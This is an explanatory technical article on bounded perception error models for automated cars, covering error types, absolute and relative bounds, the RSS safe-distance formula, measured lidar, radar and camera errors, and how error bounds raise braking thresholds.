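# Bounded sensor error models in autonomous driving and their effect on safety margins

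## What is a perception error, and what does it mean to bound it?

An automated car's perception system estimates where other road users are, how fast they are moving and what they are. The car uses this estimate to decide when to brake, give way or change lane. The estimate always differs somewhat from reality, and the difference is the perception error. Bounding the error means assuming that it never exceeds some limit, such as one metre in distance. Engineers can then design the car to keep enough extra room to stay safe for any error up to that limit. The assumption is called a bounded error model. It assigns no probabilities, so with a one-metre limit, errors of 2 cm and 90 cm are both treated only as possible.

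### From the sensor to the planner

In this invented example, a van is stopped 80 m ahead of the car. A detector, normally a neural network, draws a box around the van in a camera image, labels it a vehicle and estimates its distance, perhaps at 84 m. A tracker matches this box with boxes from earlier images, smooths the distance and estimates the van's speed. Fusion then merges the camera's track with measurements from other sensors, such as radar, which measures distance with radio waves. If the radar measures 80.5 m, the merged estimate might be 81 m. Some systems merge the raw data first and detect objects afterwards. In both cases the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, receives only the final result, here a vehicle 81 m ahead moving at 0.4 m/s.

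Every stage can reduce the error or add to it. Smoothing removes jitter but delays detection of the van starting to move. Fusion can improve a poor camera distance estimate using a good radar one, or it can wrongly assign a bridge's radar echo to the van. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, reduce the chain to two steps, a sensory channel that produces data and algorithms that interpret them. Distance, poor light and obstructions limit what reaches the sensors. The algorithms have weaknesses such as gaps in the training data and disagreement between the people who labelled it.

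The outcome is two descriptions of one scene. The true state is the actual positions and speeds, and the perceived state is what the planner receives. A hat marks the perceived version, so d is the true gap to the van (80 m) and d̂ is the perceived gap (81 m). In *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*, Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021) formally model a controller in which every state is a pair, one true and one perceived. The controller chooses its action from the perceived state, the action changes the true state, and safety is a condition on the true state alone. In *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the perceived environment as the true environment plus an error, which lets them study the error without modelling the camera, the network and the tracker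 one by one.

The planner cannot subtract the error because it never knows the true state. Czarnecki and Salay point out that, for this reason, measurement science has largely stopped treating accuracy as a number and estimates uncertainty instead. Engineers can estimate the error itself only in testing, where a better instrument or a human labeller provides an approximate true state to compare against.

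### Four kinds of error, and the one that a number can limit

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, writing for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, list four ways in which a sensing system can go wrong:

- Wrong measurement: the system detects the van but puts it at 84 m, or gives it a speed it does not have.
- Miss (a false negative): the van is there and the system reports nothing.
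- Ghost (a false positive): the system reports a van on an empty road.
- Wrong meaning: the system detects an object correctly and misreads what it is or signifies, such as the colour of a traffic light.

A numerical bound covers only wrong measurements. A bound of one metre on the difference between d̂ and d applies only when both values exist. A missed object has no d̂, a ghost has no d, and misreading a red light as green involves no distance. So a car may satisfy its distance bound on every object it detects and still hit an object it missed.

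In practice, the kinds of error overlap. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021), a large position error can also count as both a miss and a ghost, depending on how the evaluator pairs reported objects with real ones. If the van is at 80 m, the system reports it at 95 m and the evaluator pairs only objects within 5 m of each other, the evaluator records a missed van at 80 m and a ghost at 95 m, but no distance error. Under this rule, no distance error in the test data can exceed 5 m, because larger ones are counted as misses and ghosts. A distance bound taken from test data therefore means little without the pairing rule and the miss rate. The same paper notes that a speed error of about 3 m/s equals the typical difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian, so a system that uses speed to classify objects may also get the class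 wrong.

Perception errors can also be sorted by their effect on the car. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups distance and speed errors that make a dangerous situation look safe with misses, since both may keep the car from braking when it should. Errors in the other direction go with ghosts, because they can make the car brake when it doesn't need to. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) also scores ghosts and misses separately, using the speed that the car needlessly loses to a persistent ghost and the peak braking that a missed object demands.

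### Absolute, relative and mixed bounds

An absolute bound limits the error to a fixed number of metres, δ, at every distance. A relative bound limits it to a fraction ε of the true distance d, or εd. A mixed bound adds the two, δ + εd. For example, if δ = 1 m and ε = 5 per cent, the mixed bound is 1 m + 0.05d.

| Form of bound | Largest error | At a true gap of 10 m | At a true gap of 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
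| Absolute | δ | 1 m | 1 m |
| Relative | εd | 0.5 m | 5 m |
| Mixed | δ + εd | 1.5 m | 6 m |

With these values, the absolute and relative bounds are equal at a distance of δ/ε = 20 m. The relative bound is stricter at shorter distances and the absolute bound at longer ones.

Choosing an absolute or a relative error bound assumes something about how a sensor behaves, and real sensors differ widely in the size of their errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for a relative bound at long range. For a vehicle 150 m away, an absolute bound of 0.1 m requires locating it to within 10 cm, which they consider unrealistic for reasonably priced sensors. A relative bound of 0.1 allows an error of 15 m, which they consider feasible.

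A relative bound is too strict close to the car. At 20 cm, a 5 per cent bound permits an error of one centimetre, and at zero it permits none. The problem is worse for speeds, where η is the absolute bound and κ the relative one, because zero is an ordinary speed. A purely relative bound on another car's speed requires the system to measure every parked car at exactly 0 m/s. For distances, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the error by the true distance or by one metre, whichever is larger, so that the permitted error stops shrinking once the distance falls below one metre. The δ in a mixed bound solves the same problem more simply, but it permits some extra error at every distance.

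A bound can be set region by region instead of by a formula. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the possible states into regions and sets a separate error limit for each, on the expectation that errors depend more on the system's state than on the time of the reading.

### What one reading leaves open

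A bound also determines which true states could have produced a given reading. Suppose the car reads d̂ = 100 m. Under the absolute bound of 1 m, the true gap lies between 99 and 101 m. Under the 5 per cent relative bound, it lies between 100/1.05 and 100/0.95, or 95.2 and 105.3 m. This interval is not symmetric about 100 m because the 5 per cent is a fraction of the true gap. If it were a fraction of the perceived gap, the interval would run from 95 to 105 m. Under the mixed bound, the true gap lies between 94.3 and 106.3 m.

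A cautious controller takes only actions that are safe for every state in the set. Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of a heater that must bring a pool to between 30 and 40 °C, using a thermometer that can be wrong by up to 3 °C. If the thermometer reads 29 °C, a controller that trusts the reading may add 11 degrees, which would heat the water to 43 °C if it is really at 32 °C. A cautious controller considers the whole set, 26 to 32 °C, so it must add at least 4 degrees in case the water is at 26 °C and at most 8 in case it is at 32 °C.

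The example also shows that caution can handle only a limited error. If the thermometer can be wrong by 5 °C, a reading of 29 means the true temperature is between 24 and 34 °C, and only an increase of exactly 6 degrees works at both ends of that range. If the error can be any larger, no single action works for every possible temperature. The designer then has to buy a better sensor or relax the safety requirement, as Kobayashi and colleagues also advise.

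When several quantities have errors, the bound is a region instead of an interval. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) bounds the noise in a car's perception with a zonotope, a many-sided shape whose opposite sides are parallel and equal. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) lets the error vary over time within a set, and checks whether the controller stays safe under the worst sequence of errors the set allows.

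### Bias and noise

Two sensors can obey the same half-metre error bound even if one always reads half a metre long and the other varies at random between half a metre short and half a metre long. The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of error that stays constant, or varies predictably, over repeated measurements. It defines bias as an estimate of that component. Noise is the remaining component, which changes unpredictably from one reading to the next.

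Averaging repeated readings reduces noise but not bias. If the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.5 m and the readings are independent, the mean of 25 readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. But if the sensor consistently overestimates distance by 0.5 m, the mean keeps that error. Bias can be corrected by identifying and subtracting it, although Czarnecki and Salay warn that some doubt then remains about whether the correction is adequate.

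Errors that vary between readings can distort a speed estimate more than a constant offset does. Suppose a tracker calculates another car's speed from two distance readings taken 0.1 s apart, each within 0.2 m of the truth. If the first reading is 0.2 m too long and the second is 0.2 m too short, the change in distance is wrong by 0.4 m and the speed by 4 m/s. A constant offset of 0.2 m causes no speed error, because it cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other.

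A bounded error model does not distinguish between fluctuating and persistent errors. The half-metre limit permits both an error that jumps about and one that stays at the limit for an hour, so a proof that relies on the bound alone must hold for both. This makes the bound robust, but it can also make it pessimistic, since the model ignores any reduction in error from averaging. Yan and colleagues therefore split the error into parts. They model noise as normally distributed and misses as random switching between a working and a failing mode, and keep a bound only for slow disturbances such as sensor bias. In their car-following example, the failing mode loses the distance reading but keeps the speed. The switching probabilities they chose imply that distance is missing 40 per cent of the time, which is harsh, but no limit on distance error could express this kind of failure.

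### The safety envelope

Whether an error matters depends on how close the car is to danger, and for that one needs a definition of danger. The safety envelope is the set of states from which the car can still avoid a collision by a prescribed response. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of formal rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, gives one for a car that follows another in a single lane. The prescribed response is to brake, after a short delay, until the situation is safe again or the car has stopped. The car is inside the envelope as long as its gap to the car in front is at least

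d_min = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the sum comes out negative.

The formula compares the stopping distances of two cars in the worst case the rules allow. The front car, at speed v_f, suddenly brakes at b_max and stops after v_f²/(2b_max) metres. The rear car, at speed vᵣ, takes up to ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time, so it covers vᵣρ + ½aρ² metres. It then brakes from speed vᵣ + ρa at a rate of at least b_min, which takes up to a further (vᵣ + ρa)²/(2b_min) metres. The required gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's stopping distance.

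An early version of the paper had the rear car travelling at its top speed for the whole response time, which doubled the small term ½aρ². Thusitha Parakrama of Mobis Parts Europe spotted the mistake, and Braun (2018) worked through the correction in *Minimum safe distance*. The mistake made the distance slightly too long, so the error was on the safe side.

Suppose perception is exact and both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h). *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) lists the sample values ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². With these values, the rear car covers 9 m at its initial speed during the response time and 0.09 m more by accelerating. It then takes 117.05 m to brake from 30.6 m/s, while the front car stops in 56.25 m. The minimum gap is 9 + 0.09 + 117.05 − 56.25, or 69.9 m. If the front car is standing still, it has no stopping distance to subtract,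 and the minimum gap is 126.1 m.

The guarantee depends on b_min and b_max, which are assumptions about brakes and behaviour. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof fails. The proof also needs b_min to be smaller than b_max. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that when the rear car has the better brakes, the cars can collide while braking even though the rear car's computed stopping point is behind the front car's. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and there is no delay. The formula gives a minimum gap of 6.25 m. But the rear car gains 12.5 m on the front car before their speeds match, so it hits the front car from a starting gap of 10 m, which exceeds the formula's minimum. Koopman and colleagues add a second condition for these cases.

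They also observe that RSS takes the distance as known. In practice the car has to measure the gap and both speeds, so its test uses the estimates d̂, v̂ᵣ and v̂_f. If the two cars at 30 m/s have exactly known speeds and a perceived gap of 72 m, the gap appears to exceed the 69.9 m minimum by 2.1 m. With a relative error bound of 5 per cent, however, the true gap could be anything from 68.6 to 75.8 m. The car may already be too close, so a cautious controller has to brake.

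## How large are the distance and speed errors of cameras, radar and lidar?

The 5 per cent bound in that last example suits a single camera measuring distances of about 45 m. It is too strict for the same camera at 150 m, and far too loose for a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The way a sensor measures distance largely determines how its error changes with distance, and so which form of bound fits.

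### Lidar and radar time an echo

A lidar sends out a pulse of light and times its return. If the round trip takes t seconds, the distance is ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the measured distance by 15 cm, whether the object is 10 m or 200 m away, so an absolute bound suits this error.

A well-calibrated lidar has a small distance error. *Vibration Error Compensation of LiDAR Imaging with the Aiding of INS* (2026) describes a test in which engineers set reflective targets at surveyed distances of 5, 10, 20 and 30 m and took 300 readings of each. The lidar overestimated the distances by 1.2 cm, and correction reduced this bias to below 0.6 cm. The conditions were favorable, since reflective targets return far more light than a dark car does and 30 m is a short range.

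The same lidar also pointed 0.24° too far to one side. An angular error of θ radians displaces an object sideways by about Rθ at range R, so 0.24° displaces it by 13 cm at 30 m and 42 cm at 100 m. The 0.06° that remained after calibration still displaces it by 10 cm at 100 m. The sideways error grows in proportion to distance, so it needs a relative bound, while the error in measured distance has an absolute one.

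Radar also measures distance by timing an echo. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which documents the sensors on a research car, lists a long-range radar with a range of 300 m, a range resolution of 0.22 m and an angular accuracy of ±0.1°. Resolution is the smallest separation at which the radar can tell two objects apart. An angular error of 0.1° shifts an object's measured position sideways by 17 cm at 100 m and 52 cm at 300 m. The rotating radar in *Boreas Road Trip* (2026), another driving dataset, is much coarser in direction. It resolves 4.4 cm in range but only 0.9° in angle, so at 100 m it can't separate two objects side by side unless they are at least about 1.6 m apart.

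Radar also measures speed directly, because an echo from an approaching object returns at a slightly higher frequency. This Doppler shift is 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ is the wavelength, which is 3.9 mm at the 77 GHz that car radars use. Each metre per second shifts the frequency by about 510 Hz. A radar that records for 20 ms can separate frequencies 50 Hz apart, which correspond to speeds about 0.1 m/s apart. This resolution is the same at any distance, so an absolute bound suits the speed error well. Some newer lidars, such as one on the *Boreas* car, also measure a Doppler speed at every point they hit.

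The Doppler shift depends only on motion along the line of sight. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (Cellina, Corno and Savaresi, 2025) accounts for this by projecting the two cars' relative velocity onto the line between them. Suppose a car waits 10 m short of a crossing while another car approaches along the crossing road at 15 m/s. The waiting car's radar measures 14.7 m/s when the other car is 50 m from the crossing point, 10.6 m/s at 10 m, and zero when the other car is directly in front. The tracker needs the other car's direction of travel to recover its full speed, so an error in that direction causes an error in speed.

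### From reflections to vehicles

Lidar errors grow when software estimates a vehicle's position and speed from reflections. In *Beyond the Proving Ground*, Cellina, Kriston and colleagues (2026) measured this on a French motorway for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. One car tracked another with a roof-mounted lidar and commercial software, and both carried satellite receivers that use a correction signal to reach centimetre accuracy. Relative to the satellite measurements, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.83 m in position and 0.39 m/s (1.40 km/h) in speed. The position error is about seventy times the 1.2 cm bias of the bare lidar. Laser pulses reach only the surfaces that face the sensor, so the software must infer the rest of the vehicle from assumptions about its shape and motion.

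These figures come from the 2.3 per cent of the recorded data in which both receivers reached their most accurate mode. This restriction was sensible because, without corrections, the satellite receiver in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* is accurate only to 1.2 m horizontally, which is worse than the lidar it would be used to check. A standard deviation leaves out any constant offset, so the total error may be larger.

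The team used the lidar to check whether an automatic lane-change function kept the gap that a United Nations regulation requires. When the two cars drive at nearly the same speed, that gap is about one second of travel, or 31 m at 110 km/h. The function made six lane changes with a shorter measured gap, but only three of the shortfalls exceeded three standard deviations of the measurement error, which left the other three apparent violations in some doubt.

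*Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing* (2026) reports a roadside experiment in which the root-mean-square position error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 0.84 m for lidar and 3.27 m for radar. The radar gave a usable position only 21.5 per cent of the time, against 98.3 per cent for the lidar. The experiment tested one radar at one site, and a radar that looks straight along a lane has an easier task. *Quantifying integrated safety risk in highly automated vehicles* (Lee, Dela Cruz and Sturm, 2025) cites a motorway study in which a radar's error along the road was below 1.5 m for 75 per cent of the time.

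A typical error cannot serve as a bound. If the bound were 1.5 m, the radar's error would exceed it a quarter of the time. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety case for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It concludes that no current perception system, however much engineers improve it, can be guaranteed to detect every pedestrian within 50 m with at most 1 m of error along the road.

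### One camera

A camera measures directions, and software must turn them into distances. The classic method uses the point where the vehicle ahead meets the road. Suppose the camera sits at height H above a flat road and looks parallel to it. A point on the road at distance Z then appears y pixels below the horizon, and similar triangles give y/f = H/Z, where f is the focal length in pixels. So

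Z = fH/y.

Differentiating gives dZ/dy = −fH/y², which equals −Z²/(fH). An error of n pixels in y therefore produces a distance error of about

nZ²/(fH).

For a camera with focal length f = 740 pixels mounted at height H = 1.2 m, fH = 888 pixel-metres. In the image, a vehicle 45 m away meets the road 19.7 pixels below the horizon, and an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by 2.3 m. At 90 m the vehicle meets the road only 9.9 pixels below the horizon, and a one-pixel error changes the estimate by 9.1 m. Doubling the distance quadruples the error in metres and doubles the percentage error from 5 to 10 per cent.

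Stein, Mano and Shashua (2003), in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, derived accuracy limits of this kind for a system that keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and drove it over thousands of miles of highway. *Monocular Vision Methods for Vehicle Distance Estimation* (Adrian, 2025), a summary on a circuit-board supplier's website, gives the system's error as about 5 per cent at 44 m and 10 per cent at 90 m. The formula gives 5.0 and 10.1 per cent for a one-pixel error, so the reported accuracy matches that of a camera like the one in the example if it locates the vehicle to within a pixel.

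The formula is an approximation, and it underestimates the error when the camera overestimates the distance, which is the dangerous case. If a one-pixel error moves the vehicle closer to the horizon in the image, the estimated distance is 888/8.87 = 100.1 m for a true 90 m, which is 10.1 m too long. A one-pixel error the other way gives 81.7 m, which is 8.3 m too short. An exact bound is simpler to state for the inverse of the distance. Since 1/Z = y/(fH), an error of at most n pixels means that the estimated value 1/Ẑ differs from the true value 1/Z by at most n/(fH) at any distance.

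None of the three forms in the first section follows this curve closely. An absolute bound would have to allow 10 m of error even for a car 15 m ahead. A relative bound works only up to a maximum distance, as 11.3 per cent does here up to 90 m, and it is looser than necessary for nearby vehicles. This qualifies the case that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make for relative bounds at long range, because a camera's relative error keeps growing with distance.

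Keeping the error to one pixel is also difficult. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application for Mobileye, attributes the error to software that misplaces the vehicle's lower edge, misplaces the horizon, or wrongly assumes that the road is flat. If the camera pitches by 0.1° and the software does not detect it, the horizon moves by 740 × tan 0.1° = 1.3 pixels, which adds about 12 m of error at 90 m.

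Park and Hwang (2014), in *Robust Range Estimation with a Monocular Camera for Vision-Based Forward Collision Warning*, found that the horizon moved over 12 pixels in their test-track videos and over 66 pixels in a city video with a hill. Distances calculated with a fixed horizon fluctuated wildly in the city video. When they estimated the horizon from the positions and widths of the vehicles in view, their distances were quite accurate within 50 m and less accurate beyond that.

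Distance can also be estimated from a vehicle's width. A vehicle of real width W that appears w pixels wide is at distance fW/w. This method needs neither a horizon nor a flat road, but W is unknown. Park and Hwang give a range of 1.4 to 2.6 m for real vehicles and assume 1.82 m. A vehicle 1.4 m wide therefore seems 30 per cent farther away than it is, and one 2.6 m wide seems 30 per cent nearer. This error stays within 30 per cent at every distance, but it is a bias, because a narrow car looks too far away in every image. The Mobileye application combines the two methods by estimating each vehicle's real width over many images and using the smoothed width to find the distance.

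Neural networks can estimate distance without an explicit formula, but they work from the same pixels. *Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) identifies misplaced objects as the main weakness of single-camera detectors and reports that distant objects were almost impossible to place accurately. Removing distant objects from the training data improved results for nearby ones but left the distant problem unsolved. *Real-time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (Ali, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) compared a geometric method with neural networks on three public datasets, using lidar as the reference. The geometric method had a root-mean-square error of 6.1 to 7.3 m and beat the networks on two of the three datasets.

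The main benchmark for camera-only detection on Waymo's public driving data allows for errors in estimated distance. *LET-3D-AP* (2022) introduces a score that accepts an error along the line of sight up to an adjustable percentage of the distance, then shifts the predicted box to correct it before scoring the remaining error. This is a relative bound, but the organisers chose it as a tolerance and did not derive it from measured errors. A detector with a good score may still place cars several metres from their true positions.

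### Two cameras

A stereo system compares images from two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the difference in pixels, called the disparity, is D = fB/Z, where B is the distance between the cameras. This is the single-camera equation with B in place of H and D in place of y, so an error of n pixels in disparity causes a distance error of about nZ²/(fB).

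Stereo is nevertheless much more accurate, because it needs neither a horizon nor a flat road, and software can match two images of the same surface to a fraction of a pixel. NODAR's *Disparity Error*, a test report by a maker of stereo cameras, gives disparity errors below 0.1 pixels in good weather and below 0.3 pixels in bad. With a focal length of 740 pixels and cameras 1.2 m apart, a disparity error of 0.1 pixels causes a distance error of 0.9 m at 90 m, and 0.3 pixels causes 2.7 m.

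NODAR fitted its measured distance errors to a curve proportional to the square of the distance, as the geometry predicts. It reports an error of roughly 0.5 per cent of the distance or less, even in adverse weather, but that limit cannot hold at every distance if the error grows with the square. The company reports the median error, so half of the errors were larger. It aimed the cameras at flat surfaces such as walls and signs, which are easier to measure than a moving cyclist.

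### Speed from successive distances, and delay

Without a Doppler reading, a tracker must infer speed from successive distances, as in the first section's example of a 4 m/s error. If two readings T seconds apart are each within δ of the truth, the inferred speed can be wrong by up to 2δ/T. A longer interval reduces this error, but it gives the average speed over the interval, which lags behind the current speed. If the other car brakes at rate a, its current speed is aT/2 below that average.

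The two errors add up to 2δ/T + aT/2, which has its smallest value, 2√(δa), when T = 2√(δ/a). For δ = 0.2 m and braking at 8 m/s², the best interval is 0.32 s, and the speed can still be wrong by 2.5 m/s.

No method of processing the distance readings can guarantee a smaller speed error. Suppose the car ahead has kept a steady gap and then brakes at 8 m/s². After 0.32 s it has slowed by 2.5 m/s and the gap has shrunk by 0.4 m. A sensor that read 0.2 m short at the start and 0.2 m long at the end could have reported the same distance throughout. The readings could also have been identical if the car had accelerated, so the tracker cannot distinguish the two cases.

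Real trackers usually do much better than this worst case. The lidar tracker on the French motorway had a position error of 0.83 m, for which the formula gives a worst-case speed error of 5.2 m/s, but its actual speed error was only 0.39 m/s. Its errors did not combine in the worst possible way, and the cars drove at fairly steady speeds. A speed bound η taken from speed measurements will therefore be far tighter than one calculated from the distance bound. The exception is a newly detected object. Cellina, Corno and Savaresi's racing tracker calculates an object's initial speed from its first two positions. They accept that this estimate is noisy because the tracker still converges faster than it would from an initial speed of zero.

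If single-camera software always overestimates a car's distance by 30 per cent because the car is narrow, it also overestimates the closing speed by 30 per cent, which fits a relative bound κ. Errors from misplaced pixels also grow with distance. *Camera-based vehicle velocity estimation from monocular video* (Kampelmühler, Müller and Feichtenhofer, 2018) reports an average speed error of 1.12 m/s for a small network trained on two-second clips from a single camera. The lidar and radar system that supplied the reference speeds had an error of about 0.71 m/s. When the network used only the vehicle's outline over time, its mean squared error was four and a half times as high beyond 45 m as between 20 and 45 m.

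Delay adds a distance error equal to the closing speed times the delay. If a car approaches a stationary van at 30 m/s and its distance reading is 0.1 s old, the van is 3 m nearer than the reading. While the gap is closing, this error is always in the dangerous direction, and it can easily exceed the sensor's own error. A tracker can compensate by predicting the object's position forward to the present. The racing tracker does this, and it also stores past states so that it can recalculate from the moment of measurement when a late reading arrives.

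The prediction assumes steady motion, so if the other car is braking at 8 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by 4 cm after 0.1 s and by 1 m after 0.5 s. The tracker also needs an accurate value for the delay, because at a closing speed of 30 m/s, a 10 ms error in the delay causes a 30 cm error in distance.

### Weather and difficult targets

Bad weather shortens a sensor's detection range, often more than it worsens the distance reading. Lee and colleagues cite a calculation by the International Telecommunication Union in which rain of 50 mm per hour cuts a radar's detection range from 100 m to 83.1 m. Fog affects lidar much more severely. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) estimates from two recordings from a real vehicle in heavy fog that the lidar could detect objects only up to about 17 to 19 m away. With the sample RSS values from the first section, a car must drive no faster than about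 37 km/h to stop within 18 m for a stationary obstacle.

According to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026), lidars with a wavelength of 1550 nm lose less range in fog than 905 nm lidars but need more expensive detectors. The review also reports that large raindrops can produce false reflections, which may appear as ghost objects. Some objects are hard to detect even in clear air. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that a mirror-like surface can deflect the whole laser pulse, so the lidar measures no distance.

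The amount of rain or fog an error bound can withstand is difficult to specify. Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision*, exposed radars, lidars and cameras to two years of British weather, with fixed targets up to 250 m away and instruments across the site to measure rain and visibility. In several cases, performance fell as rain grew heavier or visibility worsened. But water on the sensor windows and targets also affected the readings, and the team could not reliably identify how severe the weather must be before a sensor can no longer be trusted. Whether a bound holds in light rain may therefore depend on factors that a rain gauge does not measure, such as water on the sensor window.

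Learned image detectors have similar weaknesses. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST tested five detectors on stop signs, mostly in simulation (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). Fog and a low sun reduced performance most, and the effect grew with distance. The study measured the detectors' confidence that a sign was present, so its results are relevant to missed detections but don't give a bound on distance error.

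### Sizes and forms compared

The sizes below are typical errors or worked examples. A bound for a safety calculation would have to be larger.

| Sensor | Quantity | Typical size | Best-fitting form of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, single reflection | Distance | About 1 cm on reflective targets within 30 m | Absolute |
| Lidar, single reflection | Sideways position | 0.1 to 0.4 m at 100 m | Relative |
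| Lidar with tracking software | Vehicle position | 0.8 m | Absolute, or mixed at long range |
| Lidar with tracking software | Speed | 0.4 m/s | Absolute |
| Radar | Distance to a vehicle | Below 1.5 m for 75 per cent of the time | Absolute |
| Radar | Sideways position | 0.2 m at 100 m, for an angular error of 0.1° | Relative |
| Radar | Speed along the line of sight | About 0.1 m/s | Absolute |
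| Single camera, road position | Distance | 2.3 m at 45 m and 9 m at 90 m, for one pixel | Quadratic, or relative up to a stated distance |
| Single camera, assumed width | Distance and closing speed | Up to 30 per cent | Relative |
| Stereo cameras | Distance | 0.9 m at 90 m, for 0.1 pixels | Quadratic, or relative up to a stated distance |
| Any sensor, two readings T apart | Speed | Up to 2δ/T | Same form as the distance bound |
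| Any sensor, uncorrected delay | Distance | 3 m, for 0.1 s at a closing speed of 30 m/s | Proportional to closing speed |

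## How does an error bound change the distance at which a car must brake?

If a sensor overestimates the gap to a stopped vehicle, a car that brakes only when the perceived gap equals the minimum safe gap will brake too late. To prevent this, the car must start braking at a larger perceived gap, and the error bound determines how much larger.

Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stopped car. It takes 0.5 s to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 15 m during the response time and 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m while braking, so it needs a gap of d_min = 90 m. This is the RSS minimum gap for a stationary lead car, without the term for acceleration during the response time. The distances below are the gaps at which the car starts to respond, 0.5 s before the brakes take effect.

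### Braking for the shortest possible gap

With an absolute bound δ, a reading d̂ may come from any true gap between d̂ − δ and d̂ + δ. The car is safe only if the shortest of these is still at least d_min, so it must brake when the perceived gap falls to

d_min + δ.

For δ = 1 m, the threshold is 91 m. If the sensor reads 1 m too long, the car brakes at a true gap of 90 m. If it reads 1 m too short, the car brakes at a true gap of 92 m, 2 m earlier than necessary. The car therefore brakes at a true gap between d_min and d_min + 2δ.

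*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves a similar rule for a robot whose measured position may be wrong by up to a fixed distance. The robot makes its decisions from the measured position, while the physics follows the true one. The only change to the safety condition is to add that distance to the required gap. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof.

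A relative bound needs more care, because the percentage can refer to either gap. If it is a fraction ε of the true gap, the reading is at most (1 + ε)d. The shortest true gap behind a reading is then d̂/(1 + ε), and the threshold is

(1 + ε)d_min.

If it is a fraction of the perceived gap, the shortest true gap is (1 − ε)d̂, and the threshold is

d_min/(1 − ε).

Suppose a car must brake before the true gap falls below d_min = 90 m, and its sensor has an error bound of ε = 10 per cent. If the bound is a fraction of the true gap, the car must brake when the sensor reads 99 m. The sensor may read as little as 0.9 of the true gap, so the true gap may then be as large as 99/0.9 = 110 m. If the bound is a fraction of the reading, the car must brake at a reading of 100 m, when the true gap may be as large as 1.1 × 100 = 110 m. Under both conventions, the largest true gap at which the car may have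 to brake is d_min(1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

The 1 m difference between the thresholds is small, but it grows quickly with ε. At 30 per cent, the thresholds are 117 m and 128.6 m. A designer who has a bound relative to the perceived gap but uses the formula for a bound relative to the true gap would let the car continue without braking at a reading of 118 m, when the true gap could be as short as 82.6 m.

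A single camera that assumes every vehicle has the same width can make errors of this size, because a narrow vehicle seems farther away than it is and a wide lorry seems nearer. Braking at the 117 m threshold lets the car stop in time behind the narrow vehicle, but it also makes the car brake for the lorry at a true distance of 167 m, 77 m earlier than necessary.

### The two bounds at different speeds

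At 10 m/s the car covers 5 m while responding and 8.3 m while braking, so d_min is 13.3 m. The 10 per cent margin shrinks from 9 m to 1.3 m, and the absolute margin stays at 1 m.

| Error bound | Perceived threshold at 10 m/s | Longest true gap at braking, 10 m/s | Perceived threshold at 30 m/s | Longest true gap at braking, 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 m | 13.3 m | 90 m | 90 m |
| 1 m | 14.3 m | 15.3 m | 91 m | 92 m |
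| 10% of the true gap | 14.7 m | 16.3 m | 99 m | 110 m |
| 10% of the perceived gap | 14.8 m | 16.3 m | 100 m | 110 m |
| 1 m + 10% of the true gap | 15.7 m | 18.5 m | 100 m | 112 m |
| One pixel, single camera | 13.5 m | 13.7 m | 100 m | 113 m |

The 1 m and 10 per cent bounds on the true gap are equal at δ/ε = 10 m, which is the gap the car needs at about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h). Above that speed the margin for the 10 per cent bound keeps growing, so the choice of bound matters far more on a motorway than in a car park.

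The last row of the table uses the geometry of the single camera described earlier, for which a one-pixel error changes the inverse distance by at most 1/888 per metre. If β is this limit, the shortest true gap satisfies 1/d = 1/d̂ + β, and the threshold is d_min/(1 − βd_min). At 30 m/s this threshold is almost the same as for the 10 per cent bound. At 10 m/s the camera needs a margin of only 0.2 m, and the 10 per cent bound requires over six times as much. At 40 m/s, where d_min is 153 m, the camera needs 32 m, but the 10 per cent bound gives only 15 m.

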